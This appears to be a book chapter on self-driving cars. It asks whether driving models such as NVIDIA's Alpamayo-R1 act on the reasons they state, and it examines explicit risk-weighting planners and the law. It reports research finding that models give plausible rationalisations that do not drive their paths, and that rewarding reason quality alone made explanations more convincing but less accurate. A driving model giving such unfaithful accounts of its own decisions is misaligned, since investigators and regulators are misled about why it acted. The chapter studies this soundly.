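In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA had to ask the company what its software had responded to before each crash. A car that put its reasons into words, as Goodall proposed for the last stage of the 2014 plan, might save investigators some of this work. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a learned driving model, built by the chip company NVIDIA, that does this. It first generates a short text, such as "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers" ("ego" is the car itself), and then the path the car should take. NVIDIA promotes its Alpamayo models as a way to move beyond "black-box" planning, but the text helps an investigator only if the reason it gives is what led the model to choose that path.

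### Where the reasons came from

NVIDIA taught the model to give reasons with 700,000 labelled video segments. A human annotator first watched two seconds of driving, usually ending half a second before the driver changed speed or direction, and marked anything that might matter, such as a red light or a cyclist. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, chose what the driver did from a fixed list of 15 decisions, seven about speed and eight about steering, and wrote a short explanation linking the decision to what they had marked. This order stopped annotators from explaining a decision by something that happened after it. Annotators also threw out clips of illegal or unsafe driving.

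People checked about a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest by following similar steps. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the automatic labels, and its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time.

Observers wrote the labels without asking the drivers for their reasons, so a driver who slowed down to look for a house number might be labelled as slowing for the cyclist ahead. The model therefore learned to produce the explanation an observer would give for a human driver, and the labels do not describe how the model itself chooses a path.

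### From text to path

One part of Alpamayo-R1 is a language model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and generates the text. A second network then produces 64 points for the car to follow over about six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, of which the text takes 70. In terms of probability, the model works like this:

$$P(\text{text, path} \mid \text{scene}) = P(\text{text} \mid \text{scene}) \times P(\text{path} \mid \text{text, scene})$$

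The last term includes the scene as well as the text, so the second network can use the images and ignore the stated reason.

Learning to give reasons improved the driving. NVIDIA trained three small versions of its model on the same clips, tested them in difficult situations, and measured how far the best of six proposed paths was, on average, from the human driver's path.

| What the model learned to produce | Average error |
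|---|---|
| Path only | 0.994 m |
| Names of basic movements, then path | 0.928 m |
| Reason, then path | 0.868 m |

Giving reasons reduced the error by about 13%, but about half of that reduction came from just naming movements such as "gentle decelerate". In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with a close encounter with another road user fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error. NVIDIA also measured the average distance between such events. When it counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance was 0.86 km without reasons and 0.87 km with them.

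### Rewarding agreement

A model can improve at both tasks and still produce a path that doesn't match its stated reason. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the text described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never continued. To reduce such mismatches, NVIDIA trained a small version of the model further with reinforcement learning. An AI judge scored each reason from 0 to 5 by how well it matched the label. Separate rules identified the manoeuvre in the text and gave a point if the path matched it in both speed and steering. Other rewards favoured safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's.

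| Rewards used | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement of text and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its reasons, the reasons became more convincing but less often matched what the car would do. Anyone reading them would have trusted the car more, even though the reasons had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

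The agreement reward corrected this, but it checks only the stated action, not the reason given for it. If the text is "slow down because a cyclist is ahead", the rules compare "slow down" with the path, but nothing tests whether the cyclist made the car slow down. The judge can confirm that the label also mentions a cyclist, but a cyclist can be in the scene without affecting the path. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in wording, because a text scores zero if the rules can't identify the manoeuvre it describes. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes another driving model trained with a rule-based agreement reward.

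### Explanations and rationalisations

Seven years before Alpamayo-R1, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. An introspective explanation draws on the internal state that produced the action. A rationalisation justifies the action afterwards, and may be plausible even if it is unrelated to how the system chose the action. Researchers now usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action.

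Kim and colleagues trained two text generators to explain a driving network's actions. The driving network had an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. They trained one generator to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network and left the other's attention unconstrained. In one clip, the driving network attended to the vehicle in front. The linked generator produced the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unconstrained one produced the explanation that the car was turning right.

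Human judges then rated explanations for 250 clips. They accepted 66% from the linked generator and 64% from the free one, a difference of five clips. For another version, which used the driving network's attention map directly, they accepted 62.4%. People can check an explanation against the video, but not against what happened inside the network. They may also prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people were more satisfied with explanations that answered questions about a car's purpose than with those that answered questions about what would have changed its behaviour, though an investigator needs the second kind.

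In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) add that a reason can improve driving without being faithful. An annotator compared 200 pairs of texts from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often predicted better paths even where its reasons were no better or had got worse. They also show that a faithful text must match the path, but that a match doesn't prove the text is faithful, since a network could compute the path from the images alone and still generate a matching text.

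### Changing the stated reason

A more direct test is to change the model's written reasoning while keeping the scene the same, and see whether the path changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with a driving model they had trained on about 50,000 recorded scenes. They replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The driving score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100, when it should have fallen much further if the path followed the text.

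The model had learned a shortcut, which was to plan the car's path from a written record of its speed, past positions and route. A version trained with this record but no images scored 92.92, while a version with images and reasons but no record scored 54.56. Song and colleagues then reversed the sideways movement in the record. In one example, the model still gave correct reasons for turning left, but its path went right. They found such a contradiction in every sample they inspected.

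These were models that the researchers had trained for the study. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four that other teams had released. Even a harmless rewording can move a path slightly, so they subtracted that effect:

$$\text{effect} = D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{reworded}, \text{original})$$

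*D* is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
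| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |

ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes. Its path, like AutoVLA's, moved more when the researchers deleted the text than when they rewrote the decision. Both models seem to need some text in that position but to respond little to its content. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded most to the content. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test was trained without reinforcement learning.

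Alpamayo-1.5 is also the hardest to interpret. A false decision in its text moved its path by more than half a metre, so the text can influence the driving. But deleting the model's own text moved the path no further than rewording it did, probably because the images usually lead to the same path with or without the text. If so, the stated reason is at most a redundant cause of the path.

A small response to a false reason doesn't prove that the true reason had no effect. If the text is "nudge right" and there is a wall on the right, a good driver should ignore the text. Blanking the cameras is also such a drastic change that an effect a fifth as large could still matter on the road.

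Manalu and colleagues then checked, with the texts unaltered, whether the path ended on the side given in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but the test may understate how often those models' paths match their texts, because a car that moves half a metre left to avoid a truck will still end up to the right of where it was heading if the road bends right.

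AutoVLA's results show why a match between a model's stated reasons and its driving is weak evidence that the reasons shaped the driving. Its text and path nearly always matched, yet changing the text's content hardly changed the path. Both were probably based on the same route instruction.

The researchers also edited the camera images to remove the object that each text had named. The new texts never mentioned the missing object, so the stated reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change when the text did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

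Training may make a model's stated reasons more faithful. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when each step of its reasoning followed from the one before, and it became 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to edited images of rare situations. None of these studies tested the newest Alpamayo model, a 32-billion-parameter version that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June.

### A van and someone who may step out

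Suppose a car slows from 30 to 20 mph near a parked van and generates the text "a pedestrian may step out". Good drivers slow down for this reason, but the car might have slowed only to keep clear of a large object, or because it was already slowing down. An investigator could rerun the scene, changing one thing at a time. The table gives invented speeds, in mph, for each explanation.

| Change | Responding to the stated reason | Avoiding large objects | Continuing to slow down |
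|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Text reworded | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Text replaced by "the road is clear" | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Fence added between van and pavement | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Van removed | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Earlier slowing removed from the record | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Removing the van from the scene isn't enough to show that the car slowed for a possible pedestrian, because a car that was only avoiding large objects would also speed up. The possibility of a pedestrian is harder to test because there is no one in the scene to remove. Adding a fence that no one could step through eliminates that possibility but keeps the van. A real car could respond to several of these things at once, so the results would probably be less clear.

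To run the tests, the investigator would need:

- the images, recent motion and route instruction that the model received, with the text it generated at the time
- the exact version of the model, and enough reruns to average out chance, because the path network starts from random noise
- a way to edit the text and the images separately
- a record of whether other software changed the path before the car followed it.

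NVIDIA (2026) released the first Alpamayo model openly in January, which let outside researchers test it. If a carmaker adapted the model, investigators would need access to the adapted version.

It would be easier to ask the car whether it would have slowed without the van. Alpamayo-1.5 can answer users' questions, according to NVIDIA (2026), but it answers questions like this poorly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than the roughly 46% expected from guessing. Its score may be low partly because answers the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong. Across all 13 models, those that answered better didn't predict better paths.

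### Looking inside the network

Like stated reasons, attention maps can mislead, because a network can attend to something without using it. Kim and colleagues warn that some of the areas their maps highlight may have no effect on the driving. In the model that Song and colleagues studied, the final layer gave 19% of its attention to the stated reasons while planning a path, but replacing the decision in those reasons hardly affected the driving. The layer gave less than 2% to the images, which does fit the finding that the model could drive without them.

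Some driving networks also produce readable intermediate outputs, such as a map of where other cars will be. These outputs can show that a network failed to detect a cyclist but, like the traffic-light colour a Tesla displays, they may not affect the path it chooses.

Researchers have recently begun to examine the internal signals that lead to the path. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that a single unit in a network is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is more likely to correspond to one thing.

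In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used this method on a driving model with one camera. The features formed four groups: left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. The groups identified the planned route with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the route was one of the model's inputs. Some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or stop sign in the image. Turning individual features up or down moved the path sideways or changed the braking in a predictable way.

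That last result is stronger evidence than an attention map, because the researchers changed something inside the network and the path changed too. The camera image accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features, including its combined effects with the route and past motion. Like the models that Song and colleagues trained, this one depended heavily on what the car was already doing.

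### What the reasons leave out

NVIDIA's list of decisions includes yielding, stopping, changing lanes and moving over within a lane. Its categories of causes cover other road users, lights, signs, road layout, the route and conditions such as bad weather. In the example of the cyclist with a car approaching in the opposite lane, the model could generate "nudge left to give the cyclist clearance". This text wouldn't mention the added risk to the people in the other car, or explain why the self-driving car left the cyclist 1.2 metres instead of 1.5. The ethical choice is how much distance to leave, which appears only in the path.

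The labelling rules encourage such short reasons, because annotators had to favour the immediate cause over background conditions and leave out anything that didn't directly influence the decision. The clips that come closest to raising an ethical question show a driver not yielding to someone who wants to cross. Under the rules, these are cases where the car has right of way or the person is letting it go first, so the explanation will usually be a traffic rule or a courtesy.

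The stated reasons could hide a bias. In Portland, drivers stopped less readily for Black men waiting at the kerb, where the law didn't yet require them to stop. An annotator watching one of those drivers carry on would probably write that the car had right of way. A model trained on many such clips could learn from the cars' paths to yield less often to Black pedestrians, and learn from the annotations to cite right of way. Its reasons would match its paths, so the agreement reward wouldn't penalise the bias. To detect this, an investigator would have to change the pedestrian's skin colour in the images and compare the paths.

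Other trade-offs are in the training rewards. The part of NVIDIA's reward that scores the path has the form

$$r_{\text{path}} = \lambda_1 d^2 + \lambda_2 c + \lambda_3 j$$

where *d* is the distance from the human driver's path, *c* is 1 if the path hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and *j* measures how jerky the ride is. The collision term is the same whether the obstacle is a child or a parked car. The three weights determine how much discomfort the training will accept to avoid a crash. A regulator would have to get them from the engineers, because the model learned its reasons from labels about what was on the road.

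## Ethics written as formulas, and learned drivers held within rules

NVIDIA's reward weights affect a car only through training. Engineers can instead put weights in the car's software, which applies them to every path it considers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), of the Technical University of Munich, designed a planner that works this way in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. This top-down system is meant to share risk fairly among everyone on the road. Its ethical rule fits on one line, but some of the rule's inputs come from a neural network.

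### Risk as probability times harm

For each road user, the planner calculates

$$R = p \times H$$

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a crash with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01.

The harm score is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury. It depends mainly on how much the crash would change a road user's speed, which for road user A in a collision with B is

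$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here *m* is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The planner converts this change in speed into a harm score using American crash records, with separate figures for people inside and outside vehicles. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

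Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. But a score based on the chance of serious injury treats the two alike, except that faster crashes score higher. Goodall's plan instead began with the principle that injury is better than death.

Such scores can hide odd priorities. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* describes a Google patent in which a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could see better from the left lane. The patent gives a collision with an oncoming vehicle a harm score of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which makes a risk of 2. Interfering with a planned right turn has a harm score of only 50 but is certain, so it counts 25 times as much as the possible crash. The figures are illustrative, but readers can see them and object to them.

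### Five principles

Ten times a second, the Munich planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds. It gives each path a risk for every road user, then adds up the path's costs for risk, delay and discomfort. In the version that Geisslinger (2024) sets out in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

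for *n* road users. The weights *w* set the importance of each part:

- Total risk: $J_B$ is the average of everyone's risks.
- Equality: $J_E$ is the average difference between two road users' risks.
- The worst-off: $J_M = (\max H_i)^{\gamma}$ is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ brings this term down to a size comparable with the others.
- Responsibility: $J_R = \sum r_i R_i$, where $r_i$ runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far a person is responsible for the danger. Subtracting this term gives less weight to the risk of someone who, for example, breaks a traffic rule.

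The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path that exceeds it, unless every path does. In that case it ignores delay and comfort and chooses the path with the lowest risk cost.

Geisslinger combines the principles because each one alone can lead to strange choices. Minimising total risk would mean giving one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to avoid giving two people each a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. Equality alone would mean choosing certain, maximal harm to both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one. Protecting the worst-off would mean accepting certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to avoid a 50% chance of greater harm to each person.

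### Two ways past a cyclist

The example of the cyclist with a car approaching in the opposite lane shows how the weights work. This table uses invented risks, in thousandths. The greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, so its term makes no difference, and nobody is responsible for the danger. The weight on total risk is 0.53.

| | Tight pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 6 |
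| Cyclist's risk | 10 | 3 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 1 | 6 |
| Average risk | 4 | 5 |
| Average difference | 6 | 2 |
| Cost with an equality weight of 0.12 | **2.84** | 2.89 |
| Cost with an equality weight of 0.20 | 3.32 | **3.05** |

The planner chooses the option with the lower cost, shown in bold. Raising the equality weight from 0.12 to 0.20 moves the car away from the cyclist, and the choice changes at about 0.13. If the cyclist had broken a rule and the planner set *r* at 0.5, it would choose the tight pass with either weight. A maximum acceptable risk of 8 thousandths for each person would rule out the tight pass whatever the weights.

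The formula can also favour harm that helps nobody, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Suppose the risk of the safest person rises by a small amount *d* while everyone else's stays the same. The average risk rises by *d/n*, but the average difference falls by 2*d/n*. The total cost therefore falls whenever

$$2w_E > w_B(1 - r)$$

With weights of 0.12 and 0.53, this happens only if the safest person's responsibility is above about 0.55. With equal weights, it happens even if that person has done nothing wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility term so that the planner would never try to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit. This works for total risk, but the equality term can undo it. There is no evidence that the planner has behaved this way in tests. Still, a reader can find the flaw with a few lines of algebra, which would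 be impossible with a neural network's weights.

### Who chose the weights

The 2023 paper weighted all the principles equally as an example and left the actual weights to a future social consensus. Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey, so this top-down planner also depends on data on human judgement.

Each of the survey's nine questions described two options for two unnamed people, giving each person's chance of a collision and the harm it would do. Respondents didn't know which person they might be. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know their own position. Geisslinger removed people who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 respondents. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality.

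Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers. That is good evidence that the principles describe how people answer such questions, but the average weights are still imprecise, because nine yes-or-no choices can only place a person's weights within a broad region. The survey can't reliably distinguish an equality weight of 0.12 from one of 0.14, even though the two lead to different paths in the cyclist example.

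About 80% of the respondents were men, and most were German. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average of their answers is a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future whether they could accept a proposed setting.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner with the survey's weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The table shows the total of the harm scores from all the crashes. The "selfish" planner counted only the risk to its own car, and the "no risk term" planner counted only speed and position in the lane.

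| Planner | Own car | Others | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar (included in "others") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

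Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the planner without a risk term. Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights cut harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people by more than half, while slightly increasing harm to the car's own passengers. But harm to the remaining road users, mainly people in other vehicles, rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

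The case for mixing principles is weaker. Minimising total risk alone did better than the mixture for the car's passengers, for others as a group and overall. The mixture was better only for vulnerable people, by 0.08. These totals come from so few crashes that this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the formula leaves hidden

The planner's code is public (TUMFTM, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*), so outsiders can change the weights and rerun all 2,000 scenarios in about two days on suitable hardware. This is far more access than anyone outside Tesla or Waymo has to those companies' planners. TUM had tested the software only in simulation when it announced plans to try it on the road in a research car called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

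Geisslinger reports that the selfish and ethical planners chose such similar paths that the differences were hardly noticeable in a single scenario and appeared only in the totals. Without the code, it would be hard to tell which ethics the car was using. Written ethics can therefore be as hard to identify from a car's driving as learned ethics.

The planner also relies on a neural network to predict where other road users will go. The network's predictions extend beyond the road to places where a vehicle can't drive, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. The risk calculation also leaves out errors in detecting people. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the formula includes no risk for that cyclist, so no choice of weights can protect them.

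The harm scores also had a learned bias. In the crash records, hits on the driver's side looked worse than hits on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger found this in a model with only a few coefficients and corrected it by treating both sides alike. A similar bias in the prediction network would be much harder to find.

### Filtering a learned driver's paths

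In a simple hybrid design, a neural network proposes several paths and ranks them. Separate code then checks each path against limits, such as a minimum gap to a cyclist, and removes any that break them. The car follows the highest-ranked path that remains. If none remain, it needs a fallback, such as braking.

A learned preference can't outweigh such a check, but the check can only remove paths. It could not have restored the left swerves that the Stony Brook network never chose, unless the network still produced them as alternatives. Waymo's checks are themselves partly learned, which is a further complication.

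Geisslinger's tests of the maximum acceptable risk give some idea of how much a filter can achieve. Although its paths come from a formula, the planner without a risk term resembles a learned driver that hasn't learned to account for risk. The table gives the average risk, in hundred-thousandths, under increasingly strict limits.

| Planner | No limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
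|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 10.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Survey weights | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best limit reduced the first planner's average risk by about a third. Weighing risk when choosing a path reduced average risk by about two-thirds without any limit, and combining the two worked best. A limit is therefore a poor substitute for a planner that weighs risk, at least in these scenarios.

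Tightening the limit also stopped reducing harm after a point. With the survey weights, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of 1 in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 with the strictest limit. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other road users did not react, so slowing down or stopping could cause a crash. Real drivers would often brake, but a car that refused every risk could still never set off. This is known as the freezing robot problem.

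The checks added 145% to the time needed to plan each path. Nearly all of the extra time went to estimating risk and responsibility, and only about 0.1% to the ethical formula itself. Average speed hardly changed as the limits tightened, so the tests provide less evidence of how much the limits delay the car.

Even a rule that nothing can override needs a definition of what counts as breaking it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks paths by their risk of violating written rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the lane. The preferred path changed depending on how risk was measured and how much was allowed. For example, a path with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision passes a rule that allows 1 in 1,000, but fails a rule based on the worst possible outcome. The paper concludes that no path is best under every measure. Another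 choice is whose risk to minimise, which the planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* makes an explicit setting that engineers can change.

### Writing down what the public expects

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) argue that a car shouldn't rely only on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. They doubt that such networks understand a situation well enough to handle a new one. If a network has learned from bad examples, engineers can't simply delete what it learned without disturbing other behaviour. Engineers also can't easily explain a crash in court. Unless its goals are stated explicitly, the network may also put efficiency ahead of safety without anyone noticing.

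Their main example is GAIA-1, a model with more than 9 billion parameters that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. GAIA-1 is an awkward choice because it generates driving video and doesn't control a car. The argument about correcting and explaining networks applies better to systems such as Tesla's.

Gros and colleagues would use neural networks to recognise objects and predict movement, and a readable layer to plan the car's actions. That layer would contain an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores outcomes by how well they match society's values. They propose building it in stages:

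1. Researchers draw up a first list of things that matter, such as physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility and legality.
2. A varied sample of the public ranks them in high-risk and low-risk situations and suggests what is missing.
3. Regulators check the result against the law.
4. The researchers repeat the process as values change.

Unlike the Moral Machine, this process lets respondents add considerations and explain their answers. People could also read and dispute the list, and so catch some mistakes before cars used it on the road. But the weights would still depend on how researchers asked the questions, as the group's later survey with drawings and animations showed. Regulators would also have to decide what to do when the public wanted something unfair but legal.

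Gros and colleagues accept that written rules have their own weaknesses. Experts make mistakes when they put knowledge into rules, and the work is slow and expensive. Large sets of rules are hard to check, and reasoning with them can take too much computing. Rules also work poorly on raw camera images, so the proposal keeps neural networks for perception.

The objection that written rules fail in unforeseen situations applies more to detailed instructions than to a goal function. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the Munich car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook when there was no maximum risk but stayed behind when the limit was 1 in 10 million, although no rule mentioned scooters or overtaking. The planner could handle the situation because it calculated risk for any path.

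That flexibility covers only the factors included in the formula. The Munich planner gives animals no value, so the geese in Elluswamy's example would affect its choice only if hitting them endangered a person. A network trained on drivers who stop for geese might do better, even though nobody had specified that geese matter. Engineers could add a term for animals once they noticed the omission, but cars would drive without it until then.

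### What the law asks

A commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published the country's ethics code for automated driving in 2017. Its 20 rules are guidance, not legislation. When a crash is unavoidable, they prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger. They do allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

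The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with minimising total risk. Geisslinger replies that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so such programming is at least defensible if it reduces each person's risk to the same extent. The simulations don't show an equal reduction. Compared with the planner that had no risk term, the survey weights cut harm to the car's own passengers as a group by 23% and harm to others as a group by 65%.

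Under the German code, programming guidance should be as transparent as possible, open to the public and reviewed by an independent expert body. Systems may keep learning while in use only if they make driving safer and do not undermine the code's other rules. The code also recommends giving relevant scenarios to a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards and tests. The Munich planner meets the recommendation for transparency unusually well. A company with a learned driver could publish its training rules and test results, but publishing the network would explain little.

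European Union legislation of 2022 made some of these ideas requirements for fully automated vehicles. As Geisslinger summarises it, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also may not prioritise protecting people inside the car over people outside, which would rule out the selfish planner. This would be hard to enforce through road tests alone because the selfish and ethical paths looked so similar.

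Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. A vehicle might meet a standard of overall safety but still distribute risk unfairly. In the Munich simulations, the selfish planner caused only 2% more total harm than the ethical one, but more than twice as much harm to vulnerable people.

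The United Nations develops vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Geisslinger and colleagues cite its framework document, under which an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". The first binding UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020 for lane-keeping systems, prohibits a system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions while it is active.

Engineers can't program terms like "tolerable" or "acceptably low" until someone defines them as numbers. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024), one of the Munich planner's designers, lists such value-laden terms that still need technical definitions. In the scooter simulation, one such number determined whether the car overtook.
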